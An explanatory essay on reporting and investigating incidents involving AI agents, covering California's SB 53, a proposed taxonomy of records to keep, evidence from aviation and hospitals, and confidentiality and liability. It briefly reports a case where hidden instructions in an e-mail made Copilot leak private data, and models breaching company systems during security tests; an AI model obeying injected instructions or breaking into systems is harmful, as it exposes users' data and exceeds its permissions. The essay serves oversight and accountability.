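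California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face apparently did not qualify on that ground. Aviation's experience suggests that this threshold is too high, because incidents without injuries let people learn from failures before anyone is hurt.

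### What to keep from an AI agent

An incident report is of little use if the developer has deleted the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that investigators look for three kinds of cause and lists the records they would need for each.

| Kind of cause | What to look for | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| System | Bad training data or rewards, flawed standing instructions, faults in the code around the model | Exact version, change logs, standing instructions, settings, training documents |
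| Context | An unclear task, too much access, a faulty tool, hidden instructions in a web page | The user's request, everything the agent read, the tools and permissions it had, their errors |
| Cognitive | The agent overlooked or misunderstood something, chose badly, or carried out a good plan badly | The model's written reasoning, its answers and each action, with times |

The term "cognitive" here refers to visible errors in what an agent does and does not assume that it thinks like a person. The three kinds of cause usually occur together. In 2025, researchers found that an e-mail with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. The e-mail was part of the context, Copilot's filters missed it, and the model followed the instructions. Microsoft fixed the problem, but without the logs and the model's reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether the model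 mistook the instructions for a real request or followed them anyway. Even those records might not settle it, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

Public databases contain much less information. The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* consists mainly of a short summary that an AI program wrote from news coverage. It is enough for counting incidents, but it includes no prompts, logs or settings.

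Ezell and colleagues suggest that reports include the version, settings and tools, and leave out private details. Developers would keep the complete logs for a limited period and show them to investigators on request. For serious incidents, investigators might also need access to the model itself to rerun the events. The hardest question is how long to keep the logs. Anthropic, for example, stored most customers' data for 30 days by default. That would be too short for an incident like the one in its own tests in January 2026, which it did not find until August. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where an agent could do more damage, for example by spending a user's money. This seems a reasonable compromise, but nobody has tested the framework on a large set of real incidents.

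### Do reporting and investigation reduce accidents?

Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but engines, training and navigation also improved, so incident reporting cannot explain all of the gain. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) studied the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that seemed harmless. The study was observational, but it suggests that collecting reports is not enough unless someone recognises which seemingly harmless events could have ended badly.

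Evidence from hospitals is weaker. A 2015 review by Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues found some signs that incident reporting led hospitals to change their procedures, but little evidence that it reduced harm to patients. Hospitals often receive thousands of reports and investigate few of them.

The best evidence comes from inspections that can lead to penalties. California's workplace safety agency chose some companies for inspection at random, and David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared them with similar companies that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected companies. This result supports giving someone the power to act on what investigators find, although an inspection is not an accident investigation.

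### Cost, confidentiality and liability

Companies object that reporting costs money, and some of that money is wasted. NHTSA made a fair concession when it stopped requiring several reports on the same crash. Cost is a weaker argument against keeping logs of dangerous activities, because a company needs those logs to repair its own product.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection. An AI agent's logs may contain a user's medical questions or passwords, and a detailed account of a break-in may help the next attacker. Regulators can address much of this by giving investigators the full records and the public a redacted version. But if the company alone decides what to redact, it can also hide details that are merely embarrassing.

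Publishing raw counts can also punish honest companies. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and detects 90 of them, while another has 200 and detects 40. The first looks more than twice as dangerous, although it is safer and knows its own system better. Regulators should therefore also ask how a company looks for incidents and how much its systems are used.

Lawyers often advise a company to disclose as little as possible after an accident, because anything it says may be used in court. Aviation encourages disclosure by protecting people who report their own unintentional mistakes, but not those who conceal them. It would be harder to justify protecting a company that has injured someone, since the victim may need the facts to claim compensation. A reasonable compromise would keep investigators' conclusions out of court, as American law does for the NTSB, but leave the logs and videos available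 to both sides. Silence is also a poor strategy when others are likely to find out. Cruise was fined only $2 million in total, but it lost its permission to run driverless cars in California within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.
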